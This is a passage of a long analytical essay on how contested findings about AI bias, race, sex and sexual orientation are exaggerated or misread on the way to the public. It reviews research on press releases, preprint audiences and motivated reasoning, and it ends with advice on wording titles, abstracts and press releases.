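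Popular AI relied on a study of advice rather than hiring. For *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 scenarios in which a user admits to behaving badly, such as diverting money from a beekeeping business shared with a partner. They gave each scenario to ten models twice, once with a male user and once with a female user. In disputes within couples, the models blamed only the user in an average of 83 per cent of answers to men and 60 per cent of answers to women.

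The couples always consisted of a man and a woman, so changing the user's sex also changed the victim's. The models may have been harsher on men, more protective of women, or both, as Popular AI acknowledges. Si and colleagues also tested public disputes in which the other person's sex was unspecified. The gap in full blame was 6 points in these disputes, compared with 23 for the couples. The gap in how seriously the models took the behaviour was about 0.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.40. Public disputes differ from private ones in other ways, so the victim's sex may not account for the whole difference.

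Another AI model scored the answers, which is a weakness, but three people who did not know the user's sex agreed with the direction of its scores about four times in five. Si and colleagues also compared versions of the Chinese model Qwen and found that training it to follow instructions often made it harsher on men. This gives some support to the idea that such training affects how models treat the sexes, although the evidence comes from advice rather than recruitment.

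The study supports the claim that these ten models blamed men somewhat more readily. People can still disagree about whom this harms. A men's advocate would see a double standard, while a feminist might object that the models treat women as less responsible for their actions. In *AI’s Advice to Women?*, published two weeks before the Popular AI article, Jagielnicka (2026) argues that chatbots' advice can be particularly damaging to women.

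The audits are better evidence of bias against men in hiring. Pirate Wires (2025) had already used a hiring study to challenge what it called an "entrenched narrative" that AI is biased against women. Karvonen and Marks, Rozado, and Gao and colleagues all found that chat models tend to favour women when choosing candidates. These findings are a good reason to reject the narrative as a general rule about hiring, but the gaps of less than 0.7 points in the 2026 models are a poor basis for claiming that AI is generally biased against men.

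Results from the embedding models and the salary estimates support the claim that hiring systems disadvantage women. But past inequality can't be the whole cause, because chat models also learn from records of that past, and most recent ones slightly favoured women in the callback test. Tech Policy Press quotes a more cautious statement signed by researchers, that AI "can exacerbate bias and discrimination in society", which is compatible with bias against women or men.

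The Gender Equity Policy Institute also warns that AI makes bias harder to detect by presenting its output as objective. Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning did not mention race or sex, which is good evidence for this warning, although the candidates who benefited in that experiment were Black people and women.

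## What has been measured about how findings change on the way to the public

Several of the findings, such as the Danish beauty result, were stated more simply or more strongly as they spread. But seven findings that caused disputes can't show how often such changes happen or who usually makes them.

Researchers have measured parts of this process using health news, biology preprints, genetic ancestry tests and invented studies of gun control. None of the experiments below used a machine learning result, so applying their results to the cases takes some guesswork.

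### Press releases and the news

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked whether exaggeration starts with journalists, whom scientists often blame for it. They compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories that followed.

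They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article by giving readers more direct advice, applying a result from animals or cells to people, or presenting a correlation as a cause. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "might increase cancer risk" ranks below "increases cancer risk".

| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that had it | News that had it when the release did | News that had it when the release did not | Exaggerated releases that got coverage | Other releases that got coverage |
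|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 59% | 52% |
| Correlation turned into cause | 33% | 81% | 18% | 57% | 50% |
| Animals or cells to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 50% | 43% |

When the press release stayed within the article's claims, more than four in five news stories did too, so journalists were adding much less exaggeration than their reputation suggests. These figures are only correlations, and press officers and reporters may be inclined to exaggerate the same topics. But reporters read press releases, so the releases probably have some direct influence.

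Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggeration wins coverage, but their data don't rule it out. In all three comparisons, exaggerated press releases were about 7 percentage points more likely to get coverage. Although none of the differences was statistically significant, the margins of error allow for an advantage of more than 20 points.

The method measures exaggeration against the journal article, so it can miss overstatement in the article itself. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated exaggeration as a result. Ryali and colleagues had already called sex a "biological determinant" in their abstract, so the similar wording in Stanford Medicine's release would probably not count as exaggerated. Wang and Kosinski likewise made their claim about the origins of sexual orientation in the paper itself. For the Harrisburg software, the university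 issued a press release, but there was no public paper to compare it with.

Press releases from journals seem to be somewhat better than those from universities. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, an analysis of German medical news, cites a later study by the same group that found unsupported advice in 23 per cent of journ"releases and unsupported causal claims in 21 per cent. University press offices may also have improved after the bad publicity. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, the share of releases that overstated a correlation fell from 28 per cent in 2014 to 13 per cent in 2015. Both figures have wide margins of error, and the fall in exaggerated news was not significant.

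### A trial of cautious wording

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested whether changing a press release changes the news. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases on health research just before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording for the headline and main claim that matched the strength of the evidence. For the second, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the fourth got only a synonym change, such as "drink" for "beverage". They then collected 2,257 news items.

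Press offices often refused the suggested changes, and many had already started writing cautiously on their own. As a result, the groups' final releases were similar. In the groups assigned cautious wording, 91 per cent of main claims about observational studies were cautious, compared with 82 per cent in the others. The researchers therefore analysed the news twice, first by each release's assigned group and then by its final content.

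| In the news | Assigned the change | Not assigned it | Release contained it | Release did not contain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

Only the first two columns compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, and the only significant difference in them is the 4 points for headlines. That difference came from the group that got both suggestions, where 62 per cent of headlines matched the evidence. In the group that got only the suggestion about cautious wording, 49 per cent matched, slightly less than in the control group, though the trial was not designed to compare single groups. The differences in the last two columns are much larger, but they could partly reflect the kinds of study that press offices chose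 to describe carefully.

The trial found no loss of coverage: 55 per cent of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had assigned them cautious wording. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the releases in the two groups hardly differed and should have got similar coverage whatever journalists prefer. It is more encouraging that 66 per cent of releases containing a statement about cause and effect made the news, compared with 52 per cent of those without one. This comparison wasn't randomised, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that caveats reduce coverage.

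Even when a press release contained a caveat, four in five news items left it out. The Blaze and Fox News left out the caveat in Stanford's release on brain scans, but such omissions are usual in health news, so this one is poor evidence of political bias on its own.

Sumner's and Adams's teams both studied research that reached the public through a press office. The exchange rates for race and sex came from a pseudonymous blogger, and the X-ray study first circulated as a preprint, so better press releases can do little for findings that spread in these ways.

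### Who shares biology preprints

In *Quantifying and contextualizing the impact of bioRxiv preprints*, Carlson and Harris (2020) studied 1,800 biology preprints from the website bioRxiv. Each had received more than 50 tweets by early 2020, and together they had more than 330,000.

Many people put little about themselves in a Twitter profile, so Carlson and Harris looked at the profiles of each account's followers instead. They reasoned that people tend to connect with others like themselves, so an account probably belongs to an academic if its followers' profiles often include words such as "professor" and "genetics". They used a program to find words that tend to occur together in these profiles and to divide each preprint's audience into groups based on those words.

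Academics made up most of the audience for 96 per cent of the preprints. Among people tweeting about ecology preprints, accounts linked to the American left outnumbered those linked to the right by more than 20 to 1, while the audiences for genetics and neuroscience leaned right. One preprint, on sex differences in gene activity in the fetal brain, attracted science fiction writers, vegans, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and three right-wing groups, one of them white nationalist.

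To check the result on white nationalists, Carlson and Harris measured how far each account's followers overlapped with those of 20 prominent white nationalists. The typical overlap was 0.1 per cent, and they counted an account as affiliated if its overlap exceeded 2 per cent. For 182 preprints, about one in ten, more than 5 per cent of the people tweeting about the preprint were affiliated, and for 14 preprints more than 30 per cent were. But 71 per cent of the preprints had almost no such audience. The preprints with the largest such audiences were mostly in genetics, genomics, neuroscience, evolutionary biology and animal behaviour.

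The threshold of 2 per cent overlap is low enough that a journalist who covers the far right, or a geneticist who argues with it, might well qualify. Carlson and Harris make no claim about what any individual believes. They also didn't analyse what people wrote about the papers, so the study shows that some research on genes and behaviour reaches white nationalist networks unusually often, but not how those networks interpret it.

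The 182 preprints had a median of four mentions in mainstream news, compared with one for the rest, but the same median number of scientific citations. News coverage may have drawn the political audience, or the same subjects may attract both. The method also misses people who share an article about a study instead of the study itself. Carlson and Harris give the example of a paper on skin colour in Africa that got 374 tweets, while two journalists and their publishers got more than 700 retweets when they tweeted news articles about it.

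Eight of the preprints were compared with their published versions, which attracted more tweets overall but a smaller share from accounts close to white nationalists. Carlson and Harris, who made the comparison, call this sample extremely biased, so it does not establish that peer review protects papers from extremists. Published work can also have a large lay audience. *The apportionment of citations* used the same method on people tweeting about Richard Lewontin's 1972 paper on human genetic variation, and classed only 44 per cent of them as academics.

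The race and brain-scan studies are close in subject to the preprints with the largest white nationalist followings, so they may well have attracted similar audiences. An audit of hiring software is less likely to have done so, since it has no obvious counterpart on bioRxiv.

### When an ancestry test gives the wrong answer

The fact that people share a paper is weak evidence of what they do with it. Panofsky and Donovan (2019), in *Genetic ancestry testing among white nationalists*, studied this directly by reading discussions on Stormfront, a white nationalist website where members posted their DNA test results. These members believed that race is genetic, and some had just received genetic evidence that they were not entirely white.

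*Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* (Kampourakis and Fux, 2025), a review of research on how people understand such tests, reports 102 posts in which it was clear what the writer had hoped to find. The result was welcome in 53 and unwelcome or puzzling in the other 49. Other members put far more effort into helping people explain away bad news than into attacking them for it.

An earlier version of the study covered 2,341 replies. In *How white supremacists respond when their DNA says they're not 'white'*, Akpan (2017) reports that some replies rejected the tests altogether and trusted a family tree or a mirror instead, while others accused Jewish owners of tampering with the results. The largest group, 1,260 replies, offered an educational or scientific explanation. If a test reported 95 per cent European ancestry, members might attribute the remaining 5 per cent to statistical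 error.

That last argument has some merit. Ancestry tests compare a customer's DNA with reference groups that the company has chosen, and the estimates are rough. Akpan describes identical triplets who took the same test and got different mixtures of English, Irish, French and German ancestry. The members' mistake was applying this scepticism mainly to results they disliked. Panofsky warned against dismissing them as ignorant, because they often handled genetic information in sophisticated ways.

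Less extreme versions of this behaviour are common. Kampourakis and Fux describe interviews with 100 Americans who had taken ancestry tests, 36 of whom changed how they identified themselves. Those who did tended to choose identities that made them distinctive or had some social or psychological value, rather than simply adopting whatever the test reported.

The Stormfront study is based on people who chose to post their results, so it can't show how often white nationalists reinterpret an unwelcome test, or how many quietly leave. A DNA test is also about the person who takes it, whereas nobody's standing depended directly on the Stanford brain scans. The closest parallel in the cases may be the argument over method, in which people on every side held the measurements they disliked to a higher standard and often raised correct objections.

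### Politics and arithmetic

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people misread numbers that go against their politics. The researchers showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented study. Some were told the study was about a skin cream, and others that it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

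*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the task. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. The data support gun control, because crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with it (223 out of 298) and 84 per cent of those without it (107 out of 128). But gun control appears to increase crime because 223 is the biggest number. Researchers can reverse the result by swapping the headings "increase" and "decrease".

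In Kahan's experiment, 59 per cent of people got the answer wrong. When the table was about a skin cream, people who had done well on a numeracy test did better, whatever their politics. When it was about a gun ban, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right if it favoured their political side than if it hurt it. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who are good with numbers work through the table only when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

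The part of this result that made it famous has not held up well. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the original evidence was not especially strong. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that reproduced the effect, six that failed to and three with mixed results. Kahan and a colleague had blamed failures on small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues tested five political topics on a representative panel of 2,355 Americans. They first checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough.

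People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, and this advantage was the same at every level of numeracy. More numerate people were more accurate, even when the answer didn't suit their politics. On gun control alone, the bias appeared to be smaller among the more numerate. Only about 470 people saw that topic, so this is not a decisive test of the original experiment, but the result for all five topics together is hard to dismiss.

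Two other studies had broadly similar results. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* reports that people's reading was politically biased, but that more numerate people were no more biased than others. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* found that people read invented climate studies in a biased way, and that more numerate people judged the studies more evenly. Its test of whether numeracy changed how strongly people's own attitudes influenced them was inconclusive.

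Political bias in reading data therefore seems to be real, but the claim that clever people are more prone to it deserves little weight. People also misread data because the task is hard. Most people in Kahan's experiment failed, and even on the non-political question about a skin cream, fewer than half of those in the top half for numeracy answered correctly. Politics may have played a part when HRC and GLAAD misread 81 per cent accuracy as a 20 per cent error rate for straight men, but the mistake was also easy to make.

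Working out a classifier's precision, as with the pneumonia model in Indiana, requires a similar step. The experiments suggest that many readers would miss this step, and that a few more would miss it if they liked the headline. But Kahan's participants were given all the numbers they needed, while people who read about the face classifier in the news often had only the 81 or 91 per cent figure and could not have calculated the precision from that.

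### Belief in racial essences

The most serious worry about studies of race and sex is that they will strengthen essentialism, the belief that members of a group share an inner nature that makes them what they are. Genetic essentialism is the belief that this nature lies in DNA.

Kampourakis and Fux describe an experiment by Jo Phelan and colleagues, who surveyed 526 people in 2009. Some read a text emphasising genetic differences between races, some read that race is a social construction, and some read nothing. Another group read a text about ancestry tests, which said both that the tests measure racial ancestry and that mixed ancestry is very common. This group believed in essential racial differences about as much as those who read the text emphasising genetic differences, and more than those who read nothing.

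The result suggests that a balanced text may not have a balanced effect. News reports on the X-ray study often had a similar mixture, saying that a machine can identify race and including a scientist's explanation that race is a social construct. Readers might remember the machine better than the explanation. They might also treat an X-ray differently from DNA, since few people think of a chest X-ray as the essence of a person.

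In *Do genetic ancestry tests increase racial essentialism?*, Roth, Yaylacı and colleagues (2020) gave real ancestry tests to a random half of 802 white Americans and found no such effect on their beliefs about race on average. Essentialism fell among test-takers who knew a lot about genetics and rose among those who knew very little, though the second group was too small for the rise to be certain. Reading a general claim about race may affect people differently from receiving their own ancestry percentages, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to establish that.

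Teaching can push beliefs the other way. In *Humane genomics education can reduce racism*, Donovan, Weindling and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 15 teachers and 1,063 biology students in six American states. (Brian Donovan led this trial; Joan Donovan worked on the Stormfront study.) Each class had three weeks of ordinary genetics and three weeks on human genetic variation, in random order. In the lessons on human variation, students learned that about 95 per cent of the genetic variation among people lies within geographic populations and 5 per cent between them. American students and adults typically guess that 37 per cent lies between races. The students also learned that genes and environment both shape complex traits, and why it is hard to separate the two.

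After the course on variation, students believed less in genetic essentialism than students who had studied ordinary genetics, and the result was similar when the classes swapped courses. Donovan and colleagues estimate that 14 students must take the course for one to change their mind, or about two in a class of 30, with a margin of error from 8 students to 131. An hour-long online version also reduced essentialism among 1,001 undergraduates, and its effect did not depend on cultural values closely tied to their politics. Most of the effect appeared to come from the facts about variation within and between groups.

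These are good results for a short course, but the title goes beyond what the trial measured. Donovan and colleagues surveyed beliefs, not how students treated one another. The classroom version also required 40 hours of training for each teacher, and newspaper readers will give a caveat far less attention than that.

The lesson that worked might also leave students unprepared for the X-ray study. If they take "only 5 per cent lies between groups" to mean that nobody could tell the groups apart, they will see a classifier with an AUC of 0.98 as proof that their teacher misled them. They would also need to know that many tiny differences can add up to a reliable guess, as Edwards replied to Lewontin. An experiment could give some readers that explanation alongside the X-ray result and others the result alone, then measure their beliefs about race. The trials of genetics teaching suggest the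 explanation might help, but they did not test it.

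## How to report an ambiguous result on a contested subject

Researchers have little control over who shares their findings, but they choose the label, the title and the first number that readers see, and they can usually correct a press release before it goes out. There are arguments on both sides of most of these choices. Two examples show how researchers have handled them. In research on genes and schooling, one consortium publishes plain-language answers alongside its papers. The other example is a 2024 study of sex and gender in children's brains.

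Denying a real capability is as serious a mistake as overstating one. An employer who believes an inflated accuracy score may reject applicants based on predictions barely better than chance. People who wrongly believe the capability doesn't exist won't know they need to protect themselves, and legislators who believe the same won't see a reason to regulate it.

### Deciding whether to publish

A team should decide whether a study is justified before it collects any data, when stopping is still easy. *Wrestling with Social and Behavioral Genomics* (2023), a consensus report from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, covers research that links genes to behaviour and social outcomes. It calls for a compelling justification before anyone compares racial or ethnic groups on a sensitive trait. Everyone who wrote it agreed that the justification must at least include a convincing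 argument that the design could produce a scientifically valid answer. Some also wanted a favourable balance of social risks and benefits.

Requiring validity as a minimum is much easier than weighing risks and benefits, because other researchers can check a study's design in advance, while weighing risks and benefits requires predicting what strangers will do with a result. The minimum would have stopped the studies that took criminals' faces from one archive and everybody else's from another. But validity can't be the only test, since a perfectly valid study might produce nothing useful except a tool for finding people in hiding. A team in that position could publish the score and the method but withhold the trained model, though outsiders would then find it harder to spot mistakes.

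The emotional argument for a ban can be very strong. The Hastings Center notes that the white supremacist who murdered ten Black people in a Buffalo supermarket had cited a paper on the genetics of educational attainment in his manifesto. Erik Parens, a scholar at the center, wrote that he sympathised with the impulse to ban such research but wanted to "push back against it". Withholding research also has drawbacks. After Harrisburg University withdrew its announcement about predicting criminality, outsiders still couldn't find out what was wrong with the software. Publishing seems the better default when the design is sound and anyone could build the same classifier from standard parts.

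### When journals weigh harm

In 2022 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* announced that its editors would consider possible harm to social groups when deciding what to publish. Its publisher, Springer Nature, sets out such rules in *Editorial Principles and Guidance*. Some of the rules cover only what a careful team would do anyway, such as explaining how they sorted people into categories, why they chose those categories, and whether they controlled for confounds such as income.

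The dispute is about editors' power to refuse or retract papers. They may use it in severe cases against work that assumes one group is inherently inferior, disparages a group, or "could reasonably be perceived to undermine" a group's rights and dignity. The last criterion depends on readers' perceptions as well as on the paper. Some readers might have applied it to the study of race in X-rays, which its researchers meant as a warning about unequal care but others used as evidence that race is biological.

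Steven Pinker called the journal "an enforcer of a political creed", according to City Journal's *And Yet It Moves*. Jonathan Rauch's criticism, *Nature Human Misbehavior*, written for the free-speech organisation FIRE, is more useful because he first makes the best case he can for the rules. He accepts that editors and researchers have always considered social consequences, and that they should. He admits that he once urged a researcher to drop a book chapter that might have been empirically sound. The journal could therefore say that it was only making an old practice explicit.

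Rauch answers that such judgments are safer when many researchers, universities and funders make them separately than when a few editors make them for everyone. Scientists have tested ways to recognise a bad experiment, but harm is subjective, and editors can't predict how a finding will be used. He expects activists to demand retractions and editors to give in. The Conversation's *New ethics guidance for top science journals* raises a similar concern, that groups with something to lose could call almost any unwelcome finding an infringement of dignity.

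Rauch's best example, like the face classifiers, concerns sexual orientation. In 1956 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave psychiatrists anonymous personality assessments and found that they could not tell which came from gay men. Her work helped to persuade American psychiatrists to stop classifying homosexuality as an illness. Rauch doubts that editors would have published it if they had been screening for social harm. Springer Nature's text would protect Hooker's work because it covers the dignity of gay people, but editors in 1956 would have written a different text. Rauch goes too far when he says that authorities who suppressed research to prevent harm have "consistently been wrong", because people remember suppressed researchers who were right, such as Galileo, but nobody keeps a list of the harmful studies that editors turned down.

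In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, Clark, Jussim, Pinker and colleagues (2023) define censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than low scientific quality. They think scientists often do this to protect vulnerable people. They also concede that the benefits of censorship may sometimes outweigh the harms, and say nobody will know until researchers measure both.

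The claim that politics erodes trust is better supported, though the evidence is indirect. Clark, Isch and colleagues (2023), in *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public*, surveyed Americans about 40 institutions and found that people trusted an institution less when they thought political values affected its work. This was usually true even of people who shared the institution's politics.

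In one of their experiments, people read about an invented organisation of park rangers and voted on which of three groups, including the rangers, should get a $100 donation. The rangers won 48 per cent of the votes when they endorsed no one, 35 per cent when they endorsed Joe Biden and 17 per cent when they endorsed Donald Trump. Support also fell among each candidate's own voters when the rangers endorsed him. Among Trump supporters, it dropped from 73 to 54 per cent.

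Endorsing a presidential candidate is much more blatant than adopting an editorial policy that few people outside universities will read. When the same researchers told people how real organisations intended to handle their members' politics, the statements mostly didn't change how political the organisations seemed. The experiments therefore make the objection plausible but don't show that the 2022 rules reduced trust in science. They also don't measure how much trust a journal might lose among people its papers insult.

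A journal could keep the requirements about categories and confounds, which improve papers whatever their politics. It could also choose to refuse a sound study only when it can name a specific danger, such as the release of a working tool, and it should then publish its reasons. A team whose paper is rejected could at least ask for the reasons in writing.

### Labels, rivals and the people affected

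Researchers next have to choose a name for what the model predicts. A familiar word helps other researchers find the paper, but a narrow one is more accurate. *Functional brain networks are associated with both sex and gender in children* (Dhamala, Bassett and colleagues, 2024), for example, used scans of 4,757 American children aged 9 and 10. A year later, the children answered four questions about how they felt about and expressed their gender. Their parents answered 12, which covered the child's play and distress about being a boy or a girl.

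Anne-Lise Goddings, a paediatrician who was not involved in the study, pointed out that the questions put to parents were mostly about stereotyped play, such as how often the child played with dolls like Barbie or GI Joe. She said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at sex, gender, and brain network patterns* that this does not capture gender identity, which includes a person's own feelings. Replacing "gender" with "parent-reported gendered behaviour" would have made the title clumsier but much harder to misunderstand.

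A cut-off can mislead readers as badly as a word can. In *Brain functional connectivity, but not neuroanatomy*, Metoki, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) studied children from the same research project and called a child's sex and gender "aligned" only if the child gave the highest possible answer to all four questions. By that definition, 46 per cent of the girls and 25 per cent of the boys were "unaligned". The cut-off created a clear comparison group, but a careless reader could report that nearly half of American girls are uncomfortable being girls. Anyone who uses such a category should define it wherever the percentage appears.

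The team should then list every other explanation for the score it can think of, and test as many as its data allow. For Dhamala and colleagues, the obvious alternative was sex itself. Across all the children, their model's predictions correlated at about 0.75 with gender scores, which ran from most feminine to most masculine. But boys mostly scored at one end and girls at the other, so a model could do well by recognising sex alone. The researchers therefore trained separate models for boys and girls. The correlation with parents' answers fell to 0.08, and the models could not predict the children's own answers better than chance. The researchers deserve credit for running this test and publishing the result, because the paper would have looked much more impressive with only the first figure.

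They also put all the children from any one scanning site in either the training data or the test data, so that a model can't score well by recognising a scanner from the training data. Further checks take time, and some need data that nobody has. A team that can't rule out an important rival explanation may still publish, but it should name that explanation and the test still needed to rule it out.

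People who belong to the groups under study may see a risk or a bad question that the researchers have missed. They can change more if the team consults them before it settles the design than if it shows them a finished paper. But early consultation costs money, and the team has to decide how much power to give the people it consults. The Hastings project had a community sounding board for its own report. *Wrestling with Public Input on an Ethical Analysis of Scientific Research* (Martschenko, Callier and colleagues, 2023) describes the board's role as hard to define, because its members had no study to join as investigators and nothing obvious to oversee.

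No board can speak for a whole group. When two large LGBTQ organisations condemned the face classifier, an LGBTQ news site called their statement silly. A reasonable arrangement is for researchers to let the people they consult influence the questions, labels and safeguards, but not veto the result, and to publish any objections those people raise.

### The title, the abstract and the first number

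Many readers will see only the title and abstract, so the size of the effect belongs there. *GWAS of 126,559 individuals identifies genetic variants associated with educational attainment*, the first large study by the Social Science Genetic Association Consortium, reports in its abstract that a single genetic variant had an effect of about one month of schooling and accounted for about 0.02 per cent of the variation between people. By comparison, the variant with the largest known effect on height accounted for 0.4 per cent of the variation in height. All the measured variants together accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in schooling.

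The brain study's abstract has no such figures. It describes sex and gender as "uniquely reflected" in the brain's connections and as irreducible to one another "in biology". In the body of the paper, connectivity accounts for 59 per cent of the variation in sex but, within each sex, for less than 0.6 per cent of the variation in parents' answers about gender. If a researcher used the model of parents' answers to divide the girls into a more typical and a less typical half, about 53 in every 100 would end up in the right half, compared with 50 for a coin toss. This estimate assumes that scores and answers roughly follow bell curves. The abstract also doesn't mention that the models failed to predict the children's own answers, which were closer to what most people mean by gender.

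Dhamala and colleagues could reply that a small effect in a large sample is still interesting, and that a crude questionnaire probably makes the link look weaker than it is. The children's own answers also varied little, which makes them hard to predict. These are good reasons to publish a small effect, but the abstract should still give its size.

When a model has been tested on both familiar and outside data, the outside figure should come first. Specialists may want the familiar figure, because most earlier papers report only that, but they can find it in the results. The Stanford brain-scan study shows the risk of the reverse order, since its 90 per cent figure became famous and its 82 per cent figure for new people did not.

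The abstract or discussion should also give the classifier's precision at a realistic base rate and how much that improves on picking people at random. Without the comparison, low precision can make a useful classifier look useless.

Finally, researchers should state in the paper what result would change their minds. Without that statement, each side can treat every later finding as confirmation. Researchers may be tempted to leave it out because rivals could run the test and get that result. In the children's brain study, the researchers might have written that a failure to predict parents' answers in a second large sample would count against the link. Metoki and colleagues tried to predict the results of both questionnaires from brain scans and failed. But their test groups had only about 310 children of each sex, and a correlation as small as 0.08 would usually go undetected in groups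 of that size.

### A headline and an abstract, rewritten

Imagine that researchers train a classifier on telephone recordings from a survey that asked people how often they attend worship. Half the recordings come from people who said they go every week. These people are older on average than the rest and more likely to use a landline. The classifier gets these results:

| Measurement | Result |
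|---|---|
| AUC on unseen people from the same survey | 0.84 |
| AUC on people from a second survey | 0.68 |
| AUC on the second survey, matched on age and type of phone | 0.61 |
| Weekly worshippers flagged, second survey | 40% |
| Other people flagged, second survey | 18% |
| Adults in the country who attend weekly | 10% |

Among 1,000 adults, 100 attend weekly. The classifier would flag 40 of those 100 and 162 of the other 900, so its precision is 40 out of 202, or about 20 per cent.

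A bad headline for this study would be:

> Your voice gives away your faith: AI spots believers with 84% accuracy

And a bad sentence for the abstract:

> We show that religiosity is encoded in the human voice (accuracy = 84%), suggesting a biological basis for faith.

A better headline is less exciting:

> Phone recordings give a weak clue to who worships every week

The abstract needs three sentences to replace the one:

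> We tested a classifier on recordings from a second survey. Given one adult who reported worshipping weekly and one who did not, it scored the weekly worshipper higher 68% of the time (AUC = 0.68). This fell to 61% when we matched the two groups on age and type of phone. In a population where 10% of adults worship weekly, about 20% of the adults it flagged would be weekly worshippers. We did not test why the recordings differ.

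Each change corrects a particular mistake:

| Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Phone recordings | The model heard the line, the room and the words as well as the voice. |
| Faith, believers, religiosity | Self-reported weekly worship | This is what the survey asked. Many believers seldom attend. |
| 84% accuracy | 68% of pairs | The 84 was an AUC, and it came from the survey that supplied the training data. |
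| No mention of age or phones | 61% when matched | Part of the score came from these two confounds. |
| No precision | About 20% of those flagged | Four in five of the people flagged would be mistakes. |
| Gives away, spots | A weak clue | The model is often wrong but beats chance, even after matching. |
| A biological basis for faith | We did not test why | Upbringing, region or the habit of singing in church could also affect a recording. |

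The researchers might worry that the new headline will get no coverage, and it may well get less. A headline is also too short for most of these numbers, so they have to go in the abstract and the first paragraph of the press release.

The headline "AI cannot hear your religion, experts say", which a critic might prefer, would be as wrong as the first one. The share of worshippers among the 202 people on the classifier's list is twice that in the general population, and some of the signal remained after matching on age and phones.

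The paper could end by proposing a decisive experiment in which new volunteers read the same text aloud into the same telephone in the same room. If the classifier still scored about 0.61 on people matched for age, the voices themselves would probably differ. If it fell to 0.5, the earlier score must have come mostly from what people said or where they were calling from.

### Press text, FAQs and independent experts

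Either the researchers or a press officer can draft the press release, as long as the researchers approve the headline as well as the text. A press officer writes more clearly and knows what reporters need, but the researchers know which words would be false.

Allen's (2024) press release on the children's brains, *Research finds sex and gender identity are linked to human brain activity*, has problems that are easy to miss. Allen wrote it for the Feinstein Institutes, where Dhamala works. The headline mentions "gender identity", which the successful models did not measure. The text describes gender's "influence" on the brain, gives no effect sizes and doesn't mention that only the parents' answers were predictable.

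The causal language Allen used was already in the paper's discussion section, where Dhamala and colleagues wrote that "gender does influence the organization of brain networks in children". Dhamala then told CNN that the finding "basically just tells us that gender is influencing our brain", as Christensen reported in *A detailed look at children's brains*. But the study found only a correlation. Being treated as a boy or a girl may well shape the brain, but brain differences might also affect how children play, or something else might affect both. A press officer can't be expected to remove a claim that the researchers keep making.

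A list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) gives the team more room to explain its result. SSGAC has used FAQs since its first study. Eight people, including Benjamin and Carmichael, prepared the first one, *FAQs about "GWAS of 126,559 individuals identifies genetic variants"*, which gave four email addresses for further questions. A later SSGAC FAQ covers why the consortium helps to spread polygenic indexes, scores that add up the effects of many genetic variants, despite the risks, and what it has done to reduce those risks. The Hastings Center keeps a public collection of such documents. Its consensus report recommends FAQs, videos and careful press releases as ways to limit misuse. It also recommends putting effect sizes in abstracts, and caveats inside graphs and tables so that they stay attached if somebody copies the image.

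The main objection to an FAQ is that few people will read it. It can also become an excuse for a careless abstract that makes a bold claim and leaves the qualification 15 pages into another document. Kosinski and Wang's author note, a kind of FAQ about their face classifier, is at odds with their abstract on the origins of sexual orientation. An FAQ should be ready on the day of release and should not have to contradict the paper.

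There is weak evidence that caveats can survive press coverage. In 2018, when SSGAC published a study of 1.1 million people, the trade magazine Campus Technology put the consortium's warning in its headline, *Education Attainment Genes Identified, but Power to Predict Outcomes Minimal* (2018). One headline can't show that the FAQs caused this or that other outlets did the same. The Buffalo murders show that a determined extremist can still use a paper from a field that takes unusual care to explain its findings. The British trial of cautious press releases gives better evidence about caveats in general. They did not seem to reduce coverage, but most news stories dropped them.

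Building a caveat into the main claim is therefore safer than adding it as a separate sentence. A reporter can delete "this study did not measure gender identity" without changing anything else, but would find it harder to remove the limit from "parents' descriptions of how their children play had a very weak link to brain activity". An FAQ is still worth writing because it takes little effort and gives a reporter on a deadline an accurate answer to copy, but a team shouldn't count on it to prevent misuse.

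Independent experts can supply the criticism that a press office leaves out. The Science Media Centre, a British charity that puts journalists in touch with scientists, collected three reactions to the children's study. Goddings called the associations relatively weak and explained what the parents had been asked. Derek Hill, a professor of medical imaging, said confidence in the conclusions had to be low until someone tested the model on an independent dataset. Niall Bourke, a neuroimaging researcher, praised the study's balanced discussion and warned against misrepresenting the research in political arguments.

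Hill's demand for outside data was reasonable, but he did not mention that the model had been tested on children from scanning sites that were not in its training data, which answers part of his objection. Experts also disagreed about the study. Science Media Centre Spain's *Sex and gender are associated with distinct brain network patterns* printed Goddings's criticism beside a comment from Carles Soriano-Mas, a psychologist in Barcelona, who thought the data supported the conclusions well. A reporter who had only one of these comments would have got a very different idea of the study.

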